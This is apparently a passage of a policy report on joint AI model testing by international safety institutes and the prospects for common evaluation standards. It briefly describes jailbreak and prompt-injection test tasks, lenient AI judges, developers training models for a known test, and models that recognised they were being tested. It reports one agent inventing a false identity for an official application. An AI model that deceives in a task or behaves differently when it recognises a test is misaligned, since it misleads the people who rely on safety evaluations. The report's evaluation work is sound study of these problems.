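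On the reading test, SQuAD 2.0, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. Britain gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The American team told the model to reason step by step, spent extra time refining the instructions, and got 82.7. All three scores are correct, but they differ by more than nine points, mainly because the institutes put different amounts of effort into getting the model to perform well.

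Only the American institute ran the language test. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, but the worked examples in its prompts were all in English, which may have widened the gap.

### Safeguards in ten languages

The second exercise tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore ran the tests, and annotators from the members' institutes judged whether each answer was acceptable.

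*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%, but does not disclose which was which. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. On privacy, however, results were worse in English than in several other languages. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreaking prompts acceptably.

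These results come from a single run per language, and most languages had few annotators. Still, when an English answer and its counterpart in another language got different verdicts, the answers themselves differed in more than 80% of cases, so differences in how annotators judged do not fully explain the gaps between languages.

A third AI model graded the same answers. Its grades differed from the human annotators' in 18.9% of cases in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but in 5% or less in four of the ten languages. In the most common type of disagreement, the AI grader accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked about running a DNA test on it. The tested model's answer explained what the test would need and suggested legal advice. The AI grader accepted this answer because of the warning, while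 the human annotator thought it encouraged the test.

The right answer can also depend on the country, so two countries could run the same test identically and have good reason to grade the answer differently. One prompt involved the copyright of T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land". Canada's annotators pointed out that the copyright had expired there in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested for a violation.

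### Agents and the models that judge them

In the third exercise, the models acted as agents. Singapore gave two of the models simulated tools and 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but the agent had to read a file that contained a malicious instruction. A third group was innocent but easy to handle badly, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password.

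In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. Pass rates varied by language, from about 33% to 57% for the larger model and from 14% to 35% for the smaller.

These pass rates measure more than safety, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or could not use the tools. About 30% of the innocent tasks in English failed for one of these reasons. Incompetence can also make an agent look safer than it is. The Canadian team found that agents working in Farsi often began a harmful task but did not finish it because they could not use the tools correctly. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as their abilities improve.

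The samples were also small. With 156 tasks, chance can move a pass rate near 50% by about 8 points in either direction, so it could explain part of the gap between the larger model's pass rates in English (57%) and Farsi (47%).

Two other models judged the agents. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human annotators on 15 to 36% of tasks and the other on 23 to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient. For example, they treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as innocent. The grading instructions required the judges to work out which requests were malicious, although the testers already knew, so France tried a version without this step.

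Errors of this size would make a pass mark almost meaningless. If a judge's verdicts differed from people's on 25% of tasks, always by passing work that people failed, an agent that people passed on 46% of tasks would score 71%. The human verdicts are also an imperfect reference, because annotators disagreed about borderline cases, such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

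### Which settings changed the scores

In the cybersecurity part of the third exercise, the British, Australian and EU institutes ran two openly available models on hacking puzzles and changed one setting at a time. The table combines their results with those from the pilot. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

| What changed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Reading of answers and length limit, maths test | Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2% |
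| Prompt and examples, reading test | Scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7 |
| Harder set of hacking puzzles | One model's success rate was 10.5% instead of 67.5% |
| More randomness in the model's output, hacking | Lower for one model, little change for the other |
| Limit of 5 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, hacking | Almost none |
| Different reasoning instructions, hacking | No significant effect |
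| One tool removed, hacking | No significant effect, because agents found workarounds |

Seah and colleagues report that more randomness hurt one of the two models, but they contradict themselves on which one. In South Korea's tests of fraud and data leaks, randomness made no significant difference. Similarly, the prompt mattered a great deal for the reading test but hardly at all for the hacking puzzles. A standard therefore cannot set one list of important settings for every test, and evaluators have to try a few variations each time.

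Scores also depend on how successes are counted. Each model tried every hacking puzzle ten times. One model solved 45 of the 79 easier puzzles on some attempts and failed them on others. Counting a puzzle as solved after a single success gives a much higher score than averaging all ten attempts. The higher score is more relevant to misuse, because a criminal can keep trying. The average is a better guide for a customer who needs the model to work the first time.

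Some failures came from mistakes in the tests. The instructions for one puzzle gave the name of the file to open as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues recommend checking that every task can be solved before counting the results.

### Who ran the models

Members did very different work in the joint exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records each institute's role, based on the published reports.

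| Institute | Exercises with a recorded role | Led | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's part grew from annotating answers in the second exercise to writing ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation in the third. But Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring method, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. The United States did not take part in the third exercise.

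National wealth does not fully explain this division, since Canada has no recorded model runs either. Adan and colleagues cannot tell whether Canada and Kenya chose their roles. The reports may leave out some of the members' work, and the pilot report names only the three leaders.

The division of work matters if governments are to accept one another's results. Measurement institutes can compare their results, but an AI institute that only translates and annotates has none of its own to compare. The exercises also gave the people best placed to notice faults in the scoring little control over it. Kiswahili, Hindi and Telugu were among the languages in which the automated judges were least reliable. Kenya had the expertise in Kiswahili, but the network has no Indian member.

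Adan and colleagues propose that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. That would make exercises slower and more expensive but would show which institutes can run a test reliably.

### What the members agree on

The network's members met in Seoul in July 2026, when they completed their first joint guidance, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced. The document, International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, came 20 months after the network's founding. It is advice for outside evaluators who use existing tests and let software or another model do the grading. They should:

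- decide what they want to find out before they run anything;
- choose tests that measure it, and explain why;
- refine prompts on different questions from those that produce the final score;
- check automated judges against human ones;
- repeat each question and report the uncertainty;
- keep full logs, including the model version and all settings.

The third item guards against a common error. An evaluator who keeps adjusting a prompt until a model does well on 100 questions has partly fitted the prompt to those questions. The members suggest using 70 to 80% of the questions for adjustments and keeping the rest unseen until the end.

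The guidance mostly covers what a model can do. It leaves out how a model tends to behave, how well its safeguards hold, and how to interpret results. It also excludes studies of how much a model helps people with a task and most questions specific to agents. Two of the three joint exercises dealt largely with topics the guidance doesn't cover. The members plan to address agents next.

Individual institutes have published their own views on some harder questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems instead of models, Canada's about what evaluators should disclose, and France's about what to do first when money is short. The other members have not adopted these views.

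For details, the guidance repeatedly refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, a draft American guide to automated testing. NIST said in February 2026 that the network's emerging consensus reflected much of its own institute's work. That account flatters NIST, but the guidance's many references to the draft support it. The United States missed the third exercise but still shaped the guidance because it had a detailed draft ready for others to build on.

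### Scoring alike and prompting alike

The members agree that evaluators should always score different models' outputs in the same way. If one grader is strict and another lenient, nobody can tell whether a gap in scores comes from the models or the graders. Whether evaluators should also prompt the models in the same way depends on the purpose of the test.

Suppose model X scores 73% and model Y scores 78% with a plain prompt. With the prompt that suits each model best, X scores 83% and Y scores 80%. A firm whose staff will type plain questions should choose Y. A government that wants to know how much help a determined criminal could get needs the scores from the best prompts, where X does better. Both comparisons are fair, but if a certificate gives only a score, readers can't know which kind of prompt produced it.

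In the pilot, the institutes' different ways of reading the maths answers were a fault to correct, but their different prompts on the reading test reflected a choice about what to measure. A standard would have to make that choice explicit.

### Why AI is harder to measure than a metre

Unlike a metre rule, an AI test becomes less useful over time. The first reason is that models improve until most of them score near the top. The test is then saturated, meaning that it no longer separates good models from better ones. The members acknowledged that this had probably happened to the pilot's maths and reading tests, but they used them anyway because they were studying the testing procedure rather than the model.

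Test questions and their answers can also end up in the internet text that developers use to train models, and a model can then score well from memory. Keeping the questions secret reduces this risk but makes it harder for another institute to repeat the test. Measurement institutes don't face this trade-off when they compare metal weights, because passing a weight from one laboratory to the next does not spoil it.

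Evaluators also see only the abilities they manage to draw out. If they find no dangerous skill, the model may lack it, or their prompts may have been poor. Two institutes may even test different versions of a model without knowing it, because the companies that host it can run it with different settings or in a compressed form.

Finally, a model may recognise a test, much as Volkswagen's cars did. In the third exercise's English tasks, the larger model appeared aware of being in a simulation at least twice and the smaller one at least five times. One agent invented a false identity for an official application and then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". These counts are low, but they include only cases where the awareness showed in the model's output. According to the network's guidance, a model may notice a test without mentioning it, and measuring this is still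 an open research problem.

These errors do not reliably cancel out. Leaked questions make a model look more capable than it is, while poor prompts make it look less capable. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Poor prompts and test recognition are more worrying for a safety standard because both can make a dangerous model look safe.

### What this does to a standard that takes three years

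The European standard EN 18286 took legal effect about three years and five months after the Commission requested it. If a committee had started work in October 2021, when GSM8K was new, and made it the required test of mathematical ability, a standard that took three years would have been ready in October 2024. In the pilot the next month, a model that anyone could download scored about 96% on GSM8K.

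The formula for worn-out wall sockets gives a rough estimate for other tests. If L is the average number of years a test stays useful, the share still useful after t years is e^(−t/L). Nobody has measured L for AI tests, so the table uses several values.

| Average useful life of a test | Still useful when the standard appears, after 3 years | Still useful 5 years later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | Under 1% |
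| 2 years | 22% | 2% |
| 4 years | 47% | 14% |

If tests have a useful life of two years, a committee that wanted at least 80% of its named tests to be useful at all times would have to replace the list about every five months. It could have to do so even more often, because naming a test in a standard gives developers a reason to train for it.

Good practice in running tests should last much longer than the tests themselves. Separating the questions used for tuning from those used for scoring will still make sense when every current test is obsolete. The network's guidance consists mostly of such advice and requires no particular test. It is therefore likely to stay useful, but two evaluators could both follow it and reach different conclusions about the same model.

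### Who may evaluate

Even a good method is of little use if the developer controls the evaluator. AEF-1, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum issued in 2025, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need:

- access that at least lets them put their own questions to the model, and ideally lets them examine its internal workings;
- enough computing power to explore and repeat tests;
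- enough time;
- freedom to decide what to test, how to test it and how to present the results.

Evaluators must also be open about their methods.

In September 2026 more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. The heads of several large developers had just called for evaluators to be embedded in this way. The letter asks companies to admit several evaluating organisations with different expertise and to let them publish their disagreements. It also asks that no AI developer own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that payment not depend on the findings.

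The ban on such payments closes an obvious loophole, but an evaluator on a fixed fee may still worry about getting the next contract. Having several evaluators should help, because a company would find it harder to replace all of them after an unwelcome report.

Adan and colleagues object that most of the organisations that drafted standards such as AEF-1 already had the necessary equipment and access. They looked at eight evaluations with African evaluators and found that none documented all of AEF-1's conditions, though they concede that few academic evaluations anywhere would. The two of the eight that came closest, a Ugandan study of speech recognition and a South African study of sentiment in tweets, were limited by funding rather than by permission.

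Lowering the conditions would not solve this, because evaluators without enough time or access produce weaker evidence. Adan and colleagues instead want funders and developers to provide access for several years at a time. Many of the African projects relied on free computing credits from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. These credits can be enough to evaluate one model soundly, but the evaluators have to apply again before they can test the next.

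## Prospects for common AI evaluation and safety standards

Ten governments have agreed on how to run a basic AI test, but China is not one of them. Governments and companies tried several times in 2026 to go further, but by early December they had not produced a common safety standard.

### The forum proposed at the G7

On 17 June 2026, the G7 leaders had lunch in Évian, France, with the heads of several AI companies. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an international forum, possibly led by the United States, to set standards for advanced models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also wanted "a U.S.-led standards body", according to Tom Wheeler, a former US telecommunications regulator, in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026).

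Five days earlier, the US government had made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, so the other leaders had just seen how easily they could lose access to American AI. Chris Lehane of OpenAI told reporters that common standards might help secure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models". If the United States supplied its best models only to countries that met the standard, each country would have a reason to adopt it without waiting for the rest. But the withdrawal also gave the other leaders a reason to distrust a body led by Washington. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) describes leaders who wanted both to cooperate with the United States and to depend on it less.

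The leaders agreed to "common standards in assessments methodologies" for AI, along with shared data and impartial evaluations. That wording covers how to measure a model, but not who would write the standards or what would happen to a company that ignored them. Tanner and colleagues point out that the leaders' texts also left out the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own reporting scheme for AI companies.

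Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators and which he once chaired. The comparison is a poor fit because the board's members include China, while Lehane described a forum for "the different democratic countries".

### Rival groups

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai a year later. China's partners are mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. Chinese officials present the organisation as a way to cooperate on innovation, so it may do more to spread Chinese technology than to write standards. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, has a separate initiative that is more relevant to evaluation. In July it invited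 organisations worldwide to pool their tests and evaluation skills.

The American counterpart, Pax Silica, deals with supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths rather than the safety of models. The United States launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration, which had 24 signatories by June 2026, including the EU. The State Department plans to fund a credential system that checks the origin of chips and minerals and speeds their shipment, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. Members could one day make these credentials depend on AI safety rules too, but that is speculation.

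Each side objects to being left out. In November, when a reporter asked about an AI supply-chain agreement that the United States had signed with nine countries, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning criticised closed and exclusive "small circles" (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

Many other governments have different priorities. In consultations before the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, which all 193 member states could attend, governments ranked building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A country gains little from a common test if it lacks the staff or computers to run it. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

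### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held a first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to both Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House said the leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua continued to write "artificial intelligence".

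On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This is the closest the two countries have publicly come to discussing common evaluation methods. A week later it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

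News reports of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, seem to contradict each other. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on AI safety, while Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) stresses the leaders' differences. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records no AI agreement, but it does record Xi calling for closer coordination on AI risks and for AI to remain under human control.

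The next day, Bessent gave an American account, saying the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xi and President Biden had agreed on a narrower version, for nuclear weapons, in 2024. Trump could accept such a principle and still reject global rules, so the reports may all be partly right, and "minimum guardrails" may be a loose description of the military principle. But the principle is not yet a technical standard, because it does not define "involved" or include a way to check compliance.

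The Korean news agency Yonhap had taken the AI dialogue promised for November to mean the Shenzhen meeting itself, where the leaders did discuss AI. If the governments meant a separate meeting of officials, there is no confirmation that it took place. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

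### Five things countries could share

The table rates five candidates for common standards against the forces that mattered in the historical cases. Every rating is a judgement. The last two rows estimate the chance that most of the relevant developers or government institutes will use each candidate in practice by the end of 2031. "Likely" means above 60%, "possible" means 20 to 60%, and "unlikely" means below 20%.

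| | Vocabulary and incident reports | Test methods | Foreign test results | Risk thresholds | Outside inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private gain | Moderate | High | High between allies, low between the US and China | Low | Low |
| Dependence on others | High | Moderate | High | High | High |
| Switching cost | Low | Low | Moderate | High | High |
| Legal or buyer pressure | Some | Some | Little | Some | Little |
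| Checkability | Partial | Good for open models | Moderate | Poor | Good for chips, poor for software |
| Secrecy problem | Moderate | Small, except for weapons tests | Large | Moderate | Very large |
| Who wins | Nearly everyone | Whoever drafts the methods | Countries with strong institutes | Developers already below the limit | Rivals who learn the leader's secrets |
| **US and its allies** | Likely | Likely | Possible | Possible | Possible |
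| **US and China** | Vocabulary likely, reports possible | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

### Vocabulary and incident reports

Shared terms are easy to adopt, and some already exist. In 2022 ISO and the IEC published an AI vocabulary, written by a committee that includes American and Chinese experts. European and Californian law already require some developers to report serious incidents, and those developers would save money if they could send the same form to both authorities.

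Countries will find it harder to agree on what to report. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent breaks into an American hospital's computers during a test, and the company stops it within minutes. The US government would want to know, but the Chinese government might fear that the US would use a report to justify sanctions. Since a warning benefits the country that receives it and puts the sender at risk, each country has to expect the other to report too.

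Communication in a crisis also depends on both governments being willing to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends that the two governments start talking regularly before a crisis. This seems right, because officials who already know each other can agree on what counts as an incident before one happens.

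Some researchers want to go further and describe risks in a format that software can read. In 2024 Delaram Golpayegani and colleagues proposed "AI Cards", which record an AI system's design, uses and risks in one version for people and another for computers. A regulator could then search thousands of records for, say, hiring tools that failed a test for age bias.

The main danger is that a tidy format makes unlike numbers look comparable. Two cards might both show a 95% refusal rate, one on easy questions and the other on hard ones. A good format could reduce this problem by requiring every score to include the name of the test, the model version and the settings. Readers could then see that the scores were not comparable. Software security offers some encouragement, since a system called CVE has given publicly known flaws common reference numbers since 1999. Security teams around the world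 use these numbers even though they disagree about how serious each flaw is.

### Common test methods

A common evaluation method can save developers and governments work even if they disagree about how safe a model must be. China might adopt such a method without accepting the results of evaluations done abroad, as it did with the Common Criteria.

Models that anyone can download make a first comparison fairly easy. An American and a Chinese institute could each run the same test on the same two models, one from each country, without revealing any secrets. They could then publish their scores with the uncertainty and look for the cause of any difference between their results. They could not do this so freely with tests of skill at cyberattacks or biological weapons, because the questions and answers might help an attacker.

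The more likely obstacle is that China did not help write the existing network's guidance, which draws heavily on an American draft. If China joined now, it would be reacting to a text written by others, as ISO's members were when they rejected WAPI. A new topic, such as tests for AI agents, would be a better place to start because neither side has a settled text to defend yet.

### Acceptance of foreign test results

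How much American developers gain from mutual acceptance of assessments depends on where they sell. A company that offers the same model in the United States, Europe and Japan could undergo one assessment instead of three. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so they have no Chinese assessment to avoid. Chinese open models need no approval to reach American users. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore cover little trade, which is the main reason for rating it unlikely.

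Under a mutual acceptance scheme, one member's institute would assess a model before release and the others would rely on its report. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a more ambitious version, in which an international organisation would certify countries rather than companies by checking whether each country supervised its developers properly. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries.

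The strongest objection is that governments want their own companies to win. An institute might go easy on a national champion, or a developer might take its model to the most lenient institute. Experts from other countries could evaluate each institute, as they do under the OECD's system for chemical data. A government could also keep the right to run its own test when it doubted a report.

That reply is more convincing for allies than for rivals. It also depends on the institutes being able to check one another's work, but several members of the present network have not run a model in any joint exercise. The United States and the EU needed almost twenty years to make their agreement on medicine factories work, so "possible" by 2031 may be optimistic even for allies.

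### Common risk thresholds

Governments already disagree about which models deserve special attention. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations exceeds only the European threshold. Legislators could easily align the two figures, but computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

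Agreeing on a threshold for danger itself is harder. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe AI risks before the next summit, in Paris, but that summit ended in February 2025 without any. A common limit would disadvantage the developer whose next model exceeds it, and that developer could argue, with some justification, that the test behind the limit is unreliable. The EU's code and SB 53 avoid this dispute by letting developers set their own limits.

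Countries are more likely to agree on a narrow threshold than a general one. China's numerical pass marks mostly concern content, including political content, and no Western government would adopt them. But neither the US nor the Chinese government wants AI to help a terrorist with a biological weapon. If the two ever share a limit, it will probably cover a danger of that kind.

### Outside inspection

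In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the most advanced AI would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to inspect systems and require audits. Inspectors could catch a developer hiding a dangerous model, which exchanging test reports cannot do.

Critics object that AI is much harder to count than nuclear material. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and a missing 8 kg leaves a gap in the accounts. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about one terabyte at one byte per parameter. It fits on a pocket-sized drive, and copying it leaves the original in place. The best reply is that inspectors could count chips instead, since training a frontier model takes many thousands of them in large buildings with heavy power lines. But inspectors would still not know what the chips were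 computing.

Another weakness of the nuclear comparison is that the United States and China, as two of the five recognised nuclear powers, choose which of their civilian sites to open to the IAEA. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more encouraging case, because its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants in both countries under rules that protect trade secrets. However, those inspectors work from lists of known chemicals, and there is no comparable list of dangerous models. A developer's training methods are also worth far more to a rival than the layout of a chemical plant.

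Inspection within one country or among close allies is more realistic, since several developers have already called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. Such inspection would give foreign governments some reassurance if the evaluators could publish their findings.

### Starting without China

A forum of democracies could agree faster than a worldwide body because its members trust one another more and most of them buy the same American models. But it would leave out China, which has the second-largest share of computing power. The UN's scientific panel on AI estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, as Tanner and colleagues report. If exclusion pushed China and its partners to write competing standards, each set of standards could end up with its own laboratories, tools and laws,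 which would make a later merger more expensive.

Small international groups sometimes grow. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force, which writes rules against money laundering, in 1989, and China joined in 2007. The task force had leverage because its blacklist could make foreign banks wary of doing business with a listed country. An AI forum could withhold American models, but that would matter much less to a country that can download a Chinese model than to Japan or Germany.

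Wheeler's objection is different. His Brookings essay calls the executives' proposal self-serving and says that a voluntary framework produces only suggestions. He wants governments and civil society to help write enforceable standards. He is right that companies have little reason to write strict rules for themselves, but voluntary standards are sometimes binding in practice. European supermarkets required certificates from farms even though no law did, and large customers of AI companies could make similar demands. However, a supermarket suffers when its customers fall ill, whereas the victims of a cyberattack may never have bought anything from the company whose model made it possible.

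### The case for and against harmonising early

The best argument for adopting common tests now is that they would save time. Suppose an assessment takes three weeks and five governments each want one. If they work one after another, the developer waits 15 weeks, and its competitors may have released better models by then. A single assessment accepted by all five would take three weeks. Governments could also compare American, European and Chinese models on the same scale. Delay makes agreement harder, because each country is meanwhile writing laws and training staff around its own methods. Buyers may also hold back in the meantime, as they did with the rival modems of the 1990s.

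The tests that are easiest to harmonise may be poor ones. A multiple-choice virology test is cheap to run and gives the same result in every country, but governments want to know whether a model would help a novice do the laboratory work, and finding that out takes months. If laws cite the multiple-choice test, laboratories will build their tools around it, and anyone who proposes a better test will have to persuade them to switch.

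Developers may also train their models for a test that everyone uses. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests. Its developer trains it on requests that resemble the 500 in the common test, and its score rises to 99%, but it still refuses only 80% of other kinds of harmful requests. A certificate based on the 99% score would hide that weakness. A common test is also harder to keep secret, because every institute that receives the questions could leak them.

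Separate tests also reduce the risk that every institute misses the same dangerous ability. Suppose three institutes each have a 30% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%. If they share one test, a flaw in it affects all three, and the chance could be as high as 30%. Real institutes read the same papers and hire similar people, so the benefit of separate tests is smaller than this, but it is probably still large.

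Variety in test questions and in methods of eliciting a model's capabilities is valuable, but variety in how scores are reported or model versions are recorded does not improve safety. Governments could therefore agree early on how to report and repeat a test, use one common test with an expiry date to compare their institutes, and deliberately keep their other tests different. Developers would save less money than they would with fully common tests because they would still face several assessments, though each would be easier to prepare for.

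### Where the historical cases may mislead

AI changes much faster than plugs or food. The UN panel reports that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow about 60 to 1,200 times over the 41 months between the Commission's request for EN 18286 and the standard's legal effect. An AI standard may therefore describe a kind of system that nobody sells any more, whereas a socket standard from 1986 still describes a usable socket. However, fast replacement also helps new standards spread. If developers replace their models after a year on average, the replacement formula gives 90% conversion to a new standard in 2.3 years, compared with 92 years for wall sockets.

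There are also very few frontier developers, so in principle they could coordinate as the southern American railways did in 1886, and a government can negotiate with each of them individually. But a single refusal matters more than it does in farming, where shoppers are hardly less safe if one farm in 10,000 ignores a residue limit. A frontier developer that ignores a safety standard may be the one with the most dangerous model.

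AI's military value makes the 5G precedent less encouraging. 5G products were mostly civilian, but the same AI model can write a school essay and look for weaknesses in a power company's software. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. In the same interview where he praised the agreement on military decisions, Bessent called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reported. Governments that think this way may accept common standards for commercial models but exempt the ones they use themselves.

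Finally, customs officers cannot stop a file that people have already downloaded, as they can a shipment of pork. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can remove its safeguards with some further training, and no authority can recall the copies. A safety standard for such a model has to take effect before release, and it protects people in other countries only if the developer's own government applies it. Open weights do help with measurement, because every institute can test exactly the same file, whereas the metal kilograms that countries once used as standards differed slightly in mass.
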